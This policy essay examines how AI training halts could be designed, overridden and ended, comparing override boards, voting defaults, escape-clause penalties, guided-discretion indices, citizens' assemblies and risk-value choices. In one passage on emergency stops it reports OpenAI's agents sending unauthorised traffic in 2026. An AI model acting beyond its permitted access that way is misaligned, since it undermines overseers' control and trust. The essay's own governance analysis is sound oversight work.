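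Even good reviewers would make dangerous mistakes. Suppose a trigger fires 100 times, and 20 of the halts are mistaken. A reviewer who judges each case correctly 90% of the time would lift 18 of the mistaken halts, but also 8 of the 80 justified ones. Nearly a third of the overrides would release a run that should have stayed stopped. If two reviewers had to agree, and their errors were unrelated, they would lift only one justified halt, but about four mistaken halts would stay in place instead of two. Their errors would be related, however, if they relied on the same tests or had worked for the same company.

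The choice of reviewer affects who gets the blame. A minister with no power to override can truthfully say that she couldn't have ended the halt, though critics may blame her for giving the power away. The power could go to a board instead. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) models a central bank committee whose members serve overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation, while others would raise inflation to help the economy. The public can't tell which are which, so a new member of the second kind has a reason to vote for zero inflation at first and earn a reputation for toughness. He gives up that reputation only when an economic shock is large enough to make it worthwhile.

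If new members of an AI override board wanted a reputation for strictness, they might likewise turn down weak requests but grant an override when a halt was doing obvious harm. A member who hoped for a job at an AI company might prefer a different reputation.

### Ten states and a majority of seven

Suppose ten states share a halt and need seven votes to decide anything. Any four states can then block a decision, which keeps the halt in force if it continues until lifted, but ends it if it lapses unless confirmed.

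| States that want the halt | If it continues unless seven lift it | If it lapses unless seven confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | Ends | Ends |
| Four, five or six | Continues | Ends |
| Seven or more | Continues | Continues |

The default matters even more if some states would rather not take sides. Suppose three states vote to keep a halt, three vote to lift it and four abstain. The halt continues if lifting it requires seven votes, but ends if keeping it requires seven. An abstention always supports the default, and a government that abstains usually attracts less blame than one that votes. Drafters who expect governments to avoid responsibility therefore have to decide whether they would rather risk keeping an unnecessary halt or ending a necessary one when nobody acts. The EU's fines and the UN sanctions on Iran both depended on this choice of default.

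Vetoes further strengthen the default. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can keep the halt in place by refusing a lasting relaxation. If the halt instead needed both countries' approval every year, either could end it.

A treaty could also gradually lower the majority needed to lift a halt. Lifting it might take eight votes out of ten for the first six months, then seven, and six after two years. This would strongly protect a justified halt while the evidence was new, and later make it harder for a few states to prolong a mistaken one. However, companies would know the schedule and might wait for the easier vote.

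### A price between routine use and walking away

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann considered a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The banker keeps inflation low in ordinary years but would do too little in a severe recession. Lohmann's answer, as Mihov and Sibert explain it, was to let the government override the banker but face a penalty for doing so. In ordinary years an override isn't worth the penalty, so the banker remains independent. In a crisis it is worth it, and the banker knows this, so she changes her policy before the government has to act.

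A body in charge of an AI halt might relax it just enough to avoid an override. So a record with no overrides could mean either that nobody had interfered or that the threat of an override had led the body to relax the halt.

The British and New Zealand governments can both override their central banks. The British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert object that nobody can define such circumstances precisely, so a government may claim them when it just wants lower interest rates. A government could claim a national security emergency at least as easily under an AI treaty. Yet the Treasury did not use its power in the first twenty-five years, even during a banking crisis and a pandemic. Vague wording may do less harm when everyone would notice an override.

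Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, applied similar reasoning to trade. An escape clause lets a government temporarily protect an industry without leaving the agreement, provided it accepts a penalty, such as lowering another tariff. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little, but a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement if the penalty is too high. A government that accepts a moderate penalty shows that it intends to return to the rules.

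Invented figures can illustrate this for a halt. Suppose the halt puts a government under pressure equal to 5, 8, 3, 12, 30, 6, 9, 4, 55 and 7 units of blame in ten successive years, and leaving the agreement would bring it 50 units.

| Price of an override | What the government does |
|---|---|
| 2 units | Overrides the halt every year |
| 20 units | Overrides it in years five and nine |
| 40 units | Overrides it in year nine |
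| 60 units | Never overrides it, but leaves the agreement in year nine |

A price is seriously limited because it responds only to the strength of the pressure. The 55 units in year nine might come from good evidence that the halt was a mistake or from an unusually effective lobbying campaign. Rosendorff and Milner's governments don't need to distinguish between the two, because an undeserved tariff is rarely a disaster. An AI treaty would need a test of the evidence as well as a price.

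Trade records fit the theory fairly well. Under the GATT, the main post-war trade agreement, a government that used the formal escape clause had to compensate the exporting countries or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. They also pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits on sales. Negotiators later banned these limits and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape, hoping to bring governments back to the escape clause, but antidumping duties remained far more popular.

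Cost may be only part of the explanation, since the escape clause also required the strictest proof of harm. But AI companies would surely make a similar comparison. If an override were expensive and a medical carve-out were free, they would ask for carve-outs.

The penalty would have to differ from those used in trade. A country hurt by a new tariff can raise one of its own, and both can remove them later. If one country overrode an AI halt and its rival won the right to an equal training run, there would be two dangerous models instead of one. A safer penalty might be to cut the overriding country's training allowance by several times the number of operations it ran over the limit.

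Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties often let a state withdraw but seldom let it suspend its obligations temporarily. They suggest that leaders face fewer unexpected domestic pressures over missiles than over imports. Scher and colleagues borrow their withdrawal clause from arms control, including the condition that "extraordinary events" must have endangered the country's supreme interests. But the politics of an AI halt would be more like those of trade, because organised companies would keep asking for exceptions. A halt treaty may therefore need to allow temporary suspension, which missile treaties could do without.

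### An indicator that guides an official

A government could have an official make the final decision, guided by a public indicator, instead of having a rule decide and an official reverse it. Bank regulators call this "guided discretion". They require banks to hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, and their indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far total borrowing, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its trend. The international guideline suggests no extra capital up to a gap of two percentage points, rising evenly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of ten points. National officials can choose another figure but have to explain why.

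British officials have made good use of this freedom. In November 2017 the Bank of England decided to raise the requirement to 1%, although the indicator pointed to zero. Because officials had not followed the formula strictly, they were able to cut the requirement to zero as soon as the pandemic arrived in March 2020, so that banks could keep lending.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July, proposes a similar arrangement for the models that AI companies use internally. The public indicator would be a Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how quickly the leading companies' combined "effective compute-at-risk" was growing. For each model, this is

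effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where C is the effective compute used in training, A is how autonomously the model can act, and R is how many other systems and users it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A model with a C of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 scores 2 × 10²⁶. Officials would also look at tests for dangerous capabilities and at how fast models were improving on standard tasks for AI agents.

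When the index rose quickly, officials would tighten the safeguards, for example by isolating models from networks, restricting the tools they can use or requiring more audits. They would relax these controls in calmer periods. Mehta argues that a system that demonstrably relaxes when progress slows is more likely to survive changes of government. None of these controls halts training, but a government could use the same method to decide whether to halt it.

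Bank regulators usually announce an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer up to a year in advance but let cuts take effect immediately. In Mehta's design, a worrying test result could tighten the controls at once. A halt would also have to take effect immediately, because a company with a year's notice could finish the training run.

The index has a technical weakness because Mehta measures A and R against the most autonomous and most widely used models of the day. If every leading company's new models became much more autonomous at the same time, their scores for A would stay close to 1, and the compute-at-risk figure would not reflect the change. The tests on agent tasks might still detect it. Mehta concedes that the index can't distinguish a real acceleration from companies racing one another or copying ideas, but its main purpose is to make officials give public reasons for their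 decisions.

Mehta also lists several ways AI differs from banking. Auditors can't check a model's capabilities against a balance sheet, and no central bank can rescue the system if the safeguards fail. Ratios and tiers might therefore make the regulator look more rigorous than it is. Mehta would treat the measures as provisional and test them in exercises. That seems right, but provisional measures are a weak basis for stopping a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

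Guided discretion protects an official from blame less than an automatic trigger would. If she follows the index and it misleads her, she can point to it, but everyone knows she could have decided otherwise. If she departs from it and is wrong, critics can quote her published reasons. She would probably follow it most of the time, even when she privately disagreed. The American experiments on judges and sentencing algorithms suggest that following it would protect her less than she hoped.

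### Putting a name on the override

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that each AI company state in advance what it must check before it takes the next serious step, such as training a new model. The company would also publish how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. If building takes four months and checking takes six, unresolved questions may pile up from one model to the next, which the paper calls "review debt".

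They don't expect the line to enforce itself, because people must still use judgment to define, measure and verify the trigger. "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it," they write. An independent supervisor inside the company would decide whether the company had completed the checks, and would publish every override with a name and a reason. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, so that no company could cut off the supervisor's salary for halting its work.

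Each company would also publish a map showing who can stop a training run, who can override the stop, and which body must be told. It could do this immediately, without anyone else's agreement. Giving the supervisor power to stop a run would require a contract that took effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't have to stop alone. A company could still leave the contract or move its work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight needs legislation.

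Officials like an automatic trigger because nobody's name appears on the halt. Publishing the names of those who override it gives officials who want to avoid blame a reason to leave the halt in place. As in the earlier example of the minister, the extra blame for an override could make a halt hold even if the trigger deflected little of the blame for the halt itself.

Too much exposure to blame can make people overcautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. An official who had to sign every override might likewise refuse them all to protect herself, even when an inspector had plainly miscounted. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge her on whether she considered the evidence and answered the objections, rather than on the outcome. I doubt that newspapers would make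 this distinction after an accident.

They would also record the supervisor's decisions not to act. The Swiss bank regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the kind of records they recommend, though that doesn't make the records a bad idea. Nobody has yet tried the full arrangement on an AI company.

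### Emergency stops and emergency suspensions

Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. A supervisor could then act immediately but couldn't keep a company idle for long without that body's agreement. The length of the stop would be hard to choose. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A two-week stop in May would have ended well before anyone knew whether it was justified, and the independent body would have had to decide on an extension with poor evidence.

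Suspending a halt in an emergency is more dangerous than imposing one, because a company can usually resume an interrupted run from a saved copy, but it keeps any model it finishes during a suspension. The length of a suspension is also a poor measure of how much training it permits, because larger clusters do more computation per day. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example needed 30 days to perform 26 times the operations that MIRI's limit allows, and a cluster ten times as large would need three.

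A suspension of a halt should apply to one named training run and cap the number of operations it can use. Inspectors could keep the finished weights until they had tested the model. A government could then get a model it needed for vaccine research without letting every other company train.

### An agreement that ends after five years

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (June 2026) discusses how a limit on training compute should end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave.

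He then graded several possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by how well they reflect the real danger (accuracy), how easily governments could agree that they had been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave governments (sovereignty), and how well similar conditions have worked before (precedent). He ranked accuracy as the most important.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
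|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Some of these grades look generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, yet he writes that it's far from clear whether a good record under the restrictions would mean that development would be safe without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

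His own recommendation postpones the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the governments hadn't agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

If a limit has an end date and extending it needs everyone's consent, any one government can end the limit by refusing. The MIRI draft has no end date and provides only for a review conference every three years, so the United States or China could keep the limit in place by refusing to lift it. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide when to move to the next phase if unanimous agreement looked too unlikely.

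Companies could spend the five years preparing to resume, and they would know exactly when to lobby. The limit would also be less restrictive by then, because at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after five years would achieve what 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP did at the start. Finke accepts that a compute limit wouldn't stop this kind of progress.

A single country could leave earlier on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, and he wanted members to be able to respond before an outsider caught up. If no outsider could catch up, he wouldn't include a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice. They also mention deterrents more drastic than the surrender of chip clusters, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep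 renewing their licences.

Finke assumes that countries would have little to lose by leaving the agreement except their reputation. By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, using an override would then have to harm a government even less than leaving would, or governments would leave instead. If the penalties for leaving were stronger, drafters could attach stronger penalties to overrides too.

Expiry dates can also protect companies from the regulator. Mehta worries that a government might use safety reporting to spy on companies or punish those it disliked, and would have the regulator's powers lapse unless the legislature periodically renewed them. A halt should have its own expiry date, separate from that of the regulator's powers. Otherwise, legislators who objected to the regulator's conduct could end the halt by accident, and those who objected to the halt could pretend to be worried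 only about the regulator.

### Where the blame would fall

The last column of this table is an inference from each design, since nobody has tried any of them.

| Proposal | Who writes the rule | Who measures | Who can depart from it | Who would probably get the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Governments set the limit, and a new organisation proposes how to relax it | The new organisation | Governments together, or one government by leaving | Governments in office when the five years end |
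| Mehta | The regulator, with company participation | Companies report and the regulator checks | The regulator | The regulator, above all when it departs from the index |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | The company at first, then an independent body | The supervisor | Whoever the published map names | The person who signed the override |

Finke's design would benefit the politicians who adopt it the most, because they could take credit for the limit and leave the argument about lifting it to their successors. Mehta's regulator would get the blame for both excessive caution and excessive risk, so it would need secure funding and leaders whom a minister couldn't easily dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the decision-maker the least protection, which might make it hard to find a good person who wants the job.

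The technicians who take the measurements would also come under pressure in all three designs. A company that couldn't get an override might try to persuade them that it had never crossed the threshold. Publishing overrides but not changes to the counting rules would encourage this, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish both.

### Whose signature restarts training?

If an official certifies that training can safely resume and a disaster follows, people will treat her as though she had overridden a warning. If she waits too long, the public loses medicines or other benefits that nobody can identify, but she may hear complaints only from companies and investors. She therefore has a good reason to keep asking for more evidence.

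An expiry date removes this difficulty because training restarts without an official having to approve it. This protects officials from blame much as an automatic trigger does, but training restarts whether or not the danger has passed. A condition based on safety research tracks the danger more closely, but somebody has to judge whether the research meets it.

Officials could easily decide too early that a system is safe to restart. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days in an open challenge. If a treaty had tied the restart to the original trial, officials could have certified the system in good faith before the open challenge showed they were wrong.

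Finke envisages raising the limit gradually, which would reduce the harm from such a mistake. Governments could, for example, raise it from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one year, and it would fall back after that unless seven of the ten states confirmed the increase. An official who had approved the increase too early could let it lapse without ordering a new halt. The models trained during that year would still exist, so inspectors would need to keep their weights until the vote.

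## Does a formula hide value choices from voters?

An official who lets training resume decides how much danger is worth accepting. Drafters make the same kind of decision when they choose the threshold for a halt, but a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't look like a decision about danger, and a voter might well assume that engineers discovered it.

### The ratio behind the threshold

Suppose a halt would cost C and a disaster would cost H. If the chance of disaster without a halt is p, and the halt would remove the danger, halting is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C:

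p > C ÷ H

Two citizens, Anna and Ben, might both accept an official estimate that a planned training run has a 2% chance of disaster, and agree that stopping it would cost 10 units. But Ben rates a disaster as five times worse than Anna does, because he counts the people who would never be born as a result.

| | Cost of a halt | Harm from a disaster | Expected harm at 2% | Wants a halt if the chance is above |
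|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 200 | 4 | 5% |
| Ben | 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 1% |

Ben wants a halt and Anna doesn't. More research on the model wouldn't bring them together, because they already agree about the chance.

Suppose the chance of disaster rises in proportion to compute, from 1% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP to 5% for a run of 5 × 10²⁵. Ben would put the threshold at 10²⁵ and Anna would put it at 5 × 10²⁵. Engineers can try to estimate the chance at each level of compute, but they can't find out whether Ben is right to count the unborn. Drafters who write 10²⁵ into the formula have taken his side, even if they never discussed whether to count the unborn.

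Professional risk managers usually decide how much risk is acceptable openly, as a separate step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation makes this decision during planning, before it analyses any particular risk. Companies and the public may want very different limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) concludes that industry can't be left to set them alone.

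Legislators sometimes write a value judgment into law. Under California's SB 53, a risk can count as catastrophic if it could contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. If the drafters considered those harms equally bad, they valued each life at $20 million. They may simply have chosen round numbers, but voters can read the figures and object to them.

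### Whose losses count?

C and H each combine losses to very different people. A halt would hurt investors and some future patients, while a disaster could also kill people in countries that have no AI industry and gained little from the training. Someone with an incurable illness might reasonably consider a halt more harmful than her healthy neighbour does.

A government also has to decide whether to count foreigners' lives. Suppose a halt would cost the United States $1 trillion, a disaster would kill everybody on Earth, and officials value each life at $10 million. If they count only the 340 million Americans, a halt is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 3,400. If they count all 8.2 billion people, the threshold falls to about 1 in 82,000.

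Both thresholds are far lower than Anna's or Ben's, which may reflect the method more than AI itself. Economists estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs. Multiplying that figure by the whole human population extends it well beyond the evidence.

Future people make the calculation even harder. Economists often discount later losses, and at 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a death today. At 1% a year, it counts for more than a third. People who would never be born raise a separate problem, because some philosophers deny that failing to exist harms anyone. Any threshold is consistent with only some answers to these questions, even if its drafter refuses to discuss them.

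### Why suspected officials like numbers

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that people insist on impersonal rules when they distrust one another, a motive for wanting formulas that has little to do with elections. Officials with enough standing can use their own judgment, but those under suspicion rely on calculation so that nobody can accuse them of favouritism. Porter describes the influence that economists gained in this way as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence".

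Porter's account adds a motive to the theory of blame avoidance, in which politicians fear losing votes. A new AI regulator would have no votes to lose, but companies would suspect it of hostility and campaigners of working for the companies. On Porter's account, it would therefore want a formula even for a halt that most of the public supported.

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936, the Corps could get a flood-control project authorised only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies disliked public dams, so they argued that the Corps's calculations ignored how demand for power varied over the day. Railways made similar complaints about canals. These opponents rarely won, but they forced the Corps to defend its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and assumptions about interest rates.

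The worst fight was over a dam on the Kings River in California, which both the Corps and another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted to build. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on the balance of flood control and irrigation benefits. The agencies measured benefits by different methods and got contradictory answers, and the open political dispute lasted more than a decade. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 Issues in Science and Technology review of Porter's book, adds that small and large farmers had competing interests in the result.

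Railways and electricity companies could hire experts, so the cost-benefit rule didn't hide the conflict from them, but it made the conflict hard to follow for anyone who couldn't. An AI threshold would probably have the same effect. Nvidia's engineers could dispute how the regulator counts low-precision operations, while a voter who shared Anna's view or Ben's might not realise that the dispute concerned her.

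### Does depoliticization put people off politics?

Colin Hay, the British political scientist, thinks that governments damage democracy when they hand decisions to experts and rules. Hay (2007), in *Why Westminster must put its house in order*, quotes Lord Falconer, a minister who in 2003 said proudly that power should increasingly lie "not with politicians but with those best fitted" to use it. Hay asks why voters would think better of politics if ministers themselves regard it as a disease. He believes that such arrangements cut the link between voters and decisions, and that politicians should make tough decisions openly. A minister who followed his advice would order an AI halt herself instead of leaving it to an automatic trigger.

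In *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, Leighton writes that Hay sees politics wherever people face a real choice together and can discuss and act on it. An issue is fully depoliticized when people treat it as a matter of fate or necessity. A minister who says that science requires a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP brings the halt closer to being treated as a necessity. This can happen even while people argue about the issue. Wood points out that people may discuss immigration constantly, but if they consider only one policy, they have stopped treating it as a choice. Experts could likewise spend years debating whether the threshold should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ without anyone asking whether voters wanted a halt.

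In *On the Political* (2005), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further, arguing that conflict is a normal part of democracy and that when the main parties deny it exists, it returns in a more hostile form, often through right-wing populists. On this view, Anna and Ben need a better formula less than they need opposing politicians to vote for.

It is hard to show that depoliticization causes disaffection. In Britain, turnout at general elections fell from 71% in 1997 to 59% in 2001, after the Bank of England gained control of interest rates. That fits Hay's argument, but turnout recovered to 69% in 2017 and dropped to about 60% in 2024, all while the Bank set interest rates. Vines and Marsh (2018), in *Anti-politics*, criticise accounts that look only at what politicians do or only at what citizens expect, because the two affect each other. In a later article, *Depoliticisation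 as process, governance as practice*, Hay says the research can also explain how issues return to politics.

Hay doesn't oppose binding rules as such. He thinks we need politics because no single company can afford to protect the environment unless it is confident that its rivals will do the same. In September 2026, AI companies said much the same about slowing down. A parliament that openly debated a halt rule and then bound every company to it would be practising politics in Hay's sense. His objection applies to ministers who adopt the rule to avoid the debate.

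### What a general rule offers voters

A government without a formula still has to weigh C against H. If advisers tell a minister that a run carries a 2% chance of disaster and she lets it go ahead, she has in effect decided that C/H is above 2%. She doesn't have to tell anyone, and she may not realize she has made that judgment. A published threshold at least gives voters something to dispute. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that companies decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they choose their safeguards. If a company states its tolerance, outsiders can see when it later accepts more risk.

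A general rule also lets people argue about principles before they know who will benefit. Legislators have less reason to protect a favourite company when they discuss a limit that no company will reach for several years, but this advantage shrinks as the limit gets closer. If the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, a threshold at 100 times today's largest run is about three years away, and a different company may be leading by then. Everybody knows which company a threshold at twice today's largest run will stop, because that threshold is less than six months away.

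Rules can also protect people who have no friends in government. In an interview in *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss a welfare office where a few individuals decide who receives help by their own sense of need. Porter warns that they may respond to the suffering of people near them, and that such a system is especially bad for anyone they see as different. When officials follow a rule strictly, he says, "Nobody can make selfish choices or get special treatment." In AI, a small developer might fare much better under a fixed threshold than under a minister with personal ties to its largest competitor.

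Ravetz contrasts the closed, informal style of British regulation with the open, numerical and adversarial American one. American regulators argue more, but outsiders can usually find out what the arguments are about. In Britain, Victorian accountants and actuaries persuaded the government to rely on private understandings, partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public. Ravetz blames official complacency for much of the "mad cow" epidemic, and notes that the government had not even created a database of affected herds.

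The weakest part of this defence is the idea that a rule treats like cases alike. Two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP use the same compute, but one might produce a weather model and the other an agent that can break into computers. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewee warned that as a red line becomes more concrete, it has less to do with the danger people are worried about. A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Voters who distrust officials may accept that trade-off, because they can check a crude rule but not an official's clever judgment.

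### What 166 experts thought

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which Oxford's AI governance initiative published in August 2025, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts who should set the thresholds. The 166 respondents, from universities, governments, companies and civil society, rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set the thresholds? | Average rating |
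|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts rated input from the general public lowest, at 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions, 1.12 for AI companies and 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks. Some respondents explained that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask them how to count FLOP, but Anna and Ben don't need technical knowledge to say how bad a disaster would be.

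Respondents disagreed most about whether any thresholds should be based on training compute. They were nearly as divided over whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development. People outside the private sector tended to support using compute to choose which models to examine more closely (0.79), while those in it leaned slightly against this (−0.17). Nearly everyone agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

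Support for pausing depended heavily on the reason for it. The experts agreed that companies should stop if a model crossed a red line, meaning a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards (average score 1.27). They were less sure about models that had passed a capability threshold and lacked adequate safeguards (0.83). Their average was exactly zero on whether a risk threshold should be a strict decision rule, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable. An automatic trigger is a strict decision rule, so the experts' support for one was lukewarm at best.

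Doubts about whether a halt is feasible don't seem to explain the reluctance. Raman and colleagues cite another expert survey, in which almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model breached a threshold. Between 51% and 78% of those experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

Schuett and colleagues also asked how to justify a limit on risk. Expert opinion, limits borrowed from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all got mild support, at about 0.6 each. The experts were neutral about inferring a limit from risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. None of the 98 statements covered how much weight to give foreigners or future generations.

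The study also included a public consultation, which ran on an OECD website from July to October 2024. Forty-five people took part, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey. They recommended 37 academic papers, so they were hardly representative of the public. Twenty-six wanted governments to combine compute thresholds with other kinds, and 14 suggested looking at where a system is used and how many people it reaches. Five proposed thresholds for economic impact. These ideas extend the debate beyond a model's capabilities to its effects on people, though a halt based on the number of users would come long after training had finished.

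### Could randomly chosen citizens set the limit?

A citizens' assembly could bring in the voters whom the consultation missed. Its members, usually chosen by lot, hear from people with different views, deliberate, and vote on proposals. Ireland has used assemblies to consider constitutional changes. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended liberalising the abortion law, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) also describes a Belgian proposal for a permanent assembly that could decide whether to put a question to a referendum.

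No assembly is known to have set a limit for an AI halt. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) proposes deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue with balanced information before answering, to consider how much existential risk society should accept. AI would summarise what citizens say and help them follow the discussion. That might save time, but the organisers would have to consider whose AI they used, since its developer would have a large financial interest in the answer.

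The most useful question for an assembly is probably the one that divides Anna and Ben, which is how small the chance of disaster would have to be before they let a run go ahead. Members could answer that and leave the conversion into FLOP to engineers. Suppose five members answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The average is 3.2%, and the median, or middle answer, is 1%. If the last member changes from 10% to 50%, the average rises to 11.2% but the median stays at 1%. The assembly should use the median because one stubborn or dishonest member can't shift it far.

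Wide participation also has drawbacks. Participants in the 22-expert workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that a highly participatory process might gain legitimacy but would make agreement harder and create opportunities for strategic pressure. Politicians could also use an assembly to avoid blame. A minister who now says that the formula left her no choice could say instead that the citizens had decided. Hay would presumably object less to that excuse, since the citizens would at least have made the choice knowingly.

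### Would voting on the number reopen the conflict?

Parliaments have voted on numbers of this kind before. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. The limit had some basis in biology, because an embryo develops the first trace of a spinal cord at about that point. But the committee knew that people disagreed about what an embryo was worth, and it said openly that somebody had to draw a precise line. Parliament debated the question at length and put the limit into law in 1990.

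The 14-day rule has lasted for more than 35 years, but for most of that time it was easy to keep because nobody could grow an embryo for close to 14 days. In 2016, two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Calls to raise it soon followed, and in 2024 the British regulator proposed 28 days. Since only Parliament can change the number, the scientists have to make their case in public. So a vote on the number doesn't prevent later disputes, but it means elected politicians will have to settle them.

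Legislators who voted on an AI threshold would have to argue over it when it was set. They would also lose some of the protection from blame that attracted them to a formula, because their votes for the number would be on record. If they voted instead on an acceptable chance of disaster, they would make the value judgment themselves and leave the engineering to a technical body.

The division between legislators setting a limit and modellers estimating the risk isn't clean. Jackson and colleagues explain that enforcing a threshold may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, whereas many current methods probably produce lower bounds. If legislators set the limit at 1% and modellers put the risk from a training run between 0.3% and 3%, the choice of bound determines whether training stops. Legislators would have to specify in the law which bound to use.

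Publishing the reasoning would reopen less, because it requires no further vote. British nuclear regulators did something like this in 1988, when they published the levels of risk they considered tolerable so that the public could discuss them. The inspector of a public inquiry into a new power station had recommended it. For members of the public living near a nuclear plant, the limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. The 1% monthly risk of existential catastrophe that Lifland and colleagues used as an example adds up over a year to more than a thousand times that limit. Most voters can understand a comparison like that much more easily than a FLOP count.

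Opponents would use the published reasons, as the railways used the Corps's figures. A company could accept the 1% limit and still spend years disputing the estimate of C. The government also couldn't publish everything. Participants in the workshop wanted to reserve detailed scenarios for trusted bodies, because explaining how a model could help someone build a weapon might itself help someone build one. Voters would then have to take part of the reasoning on trust. But publishing the values attached to C and H would endanger nobody, and voters are as well qualified as anyone to judge them. If the government also published each override with the name of the official who made it, voters could compare the stated values with what officials did.

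Scheduled renewal would reopen the conflict most. If a halt rule lapses unless the legislature renews it every two years, and each vote has an 80% chance of success, the rule has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five votes. But the democratic argument for renewal is strong, because voters in 2036 may value the losses quite differently from those who chose the number ten years earlier.

A compromise would be to schedule the debate without making the rule expire. The legislature would have to vote on the acceptable chance of disaster every few years, and the old figure would stand until a majority agreed on a new one. Participants in the workshop generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable model, should prompt updates to risk models, and that a fixed calendar wasn't enough. That makes sense for the estimate of p, which a technical body could revise whenever it got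 new evidence. C and H depend on what people care about, which test results can't settle, so the legislature could reconsider them on a fixed date when no company was waiting for permission to train.
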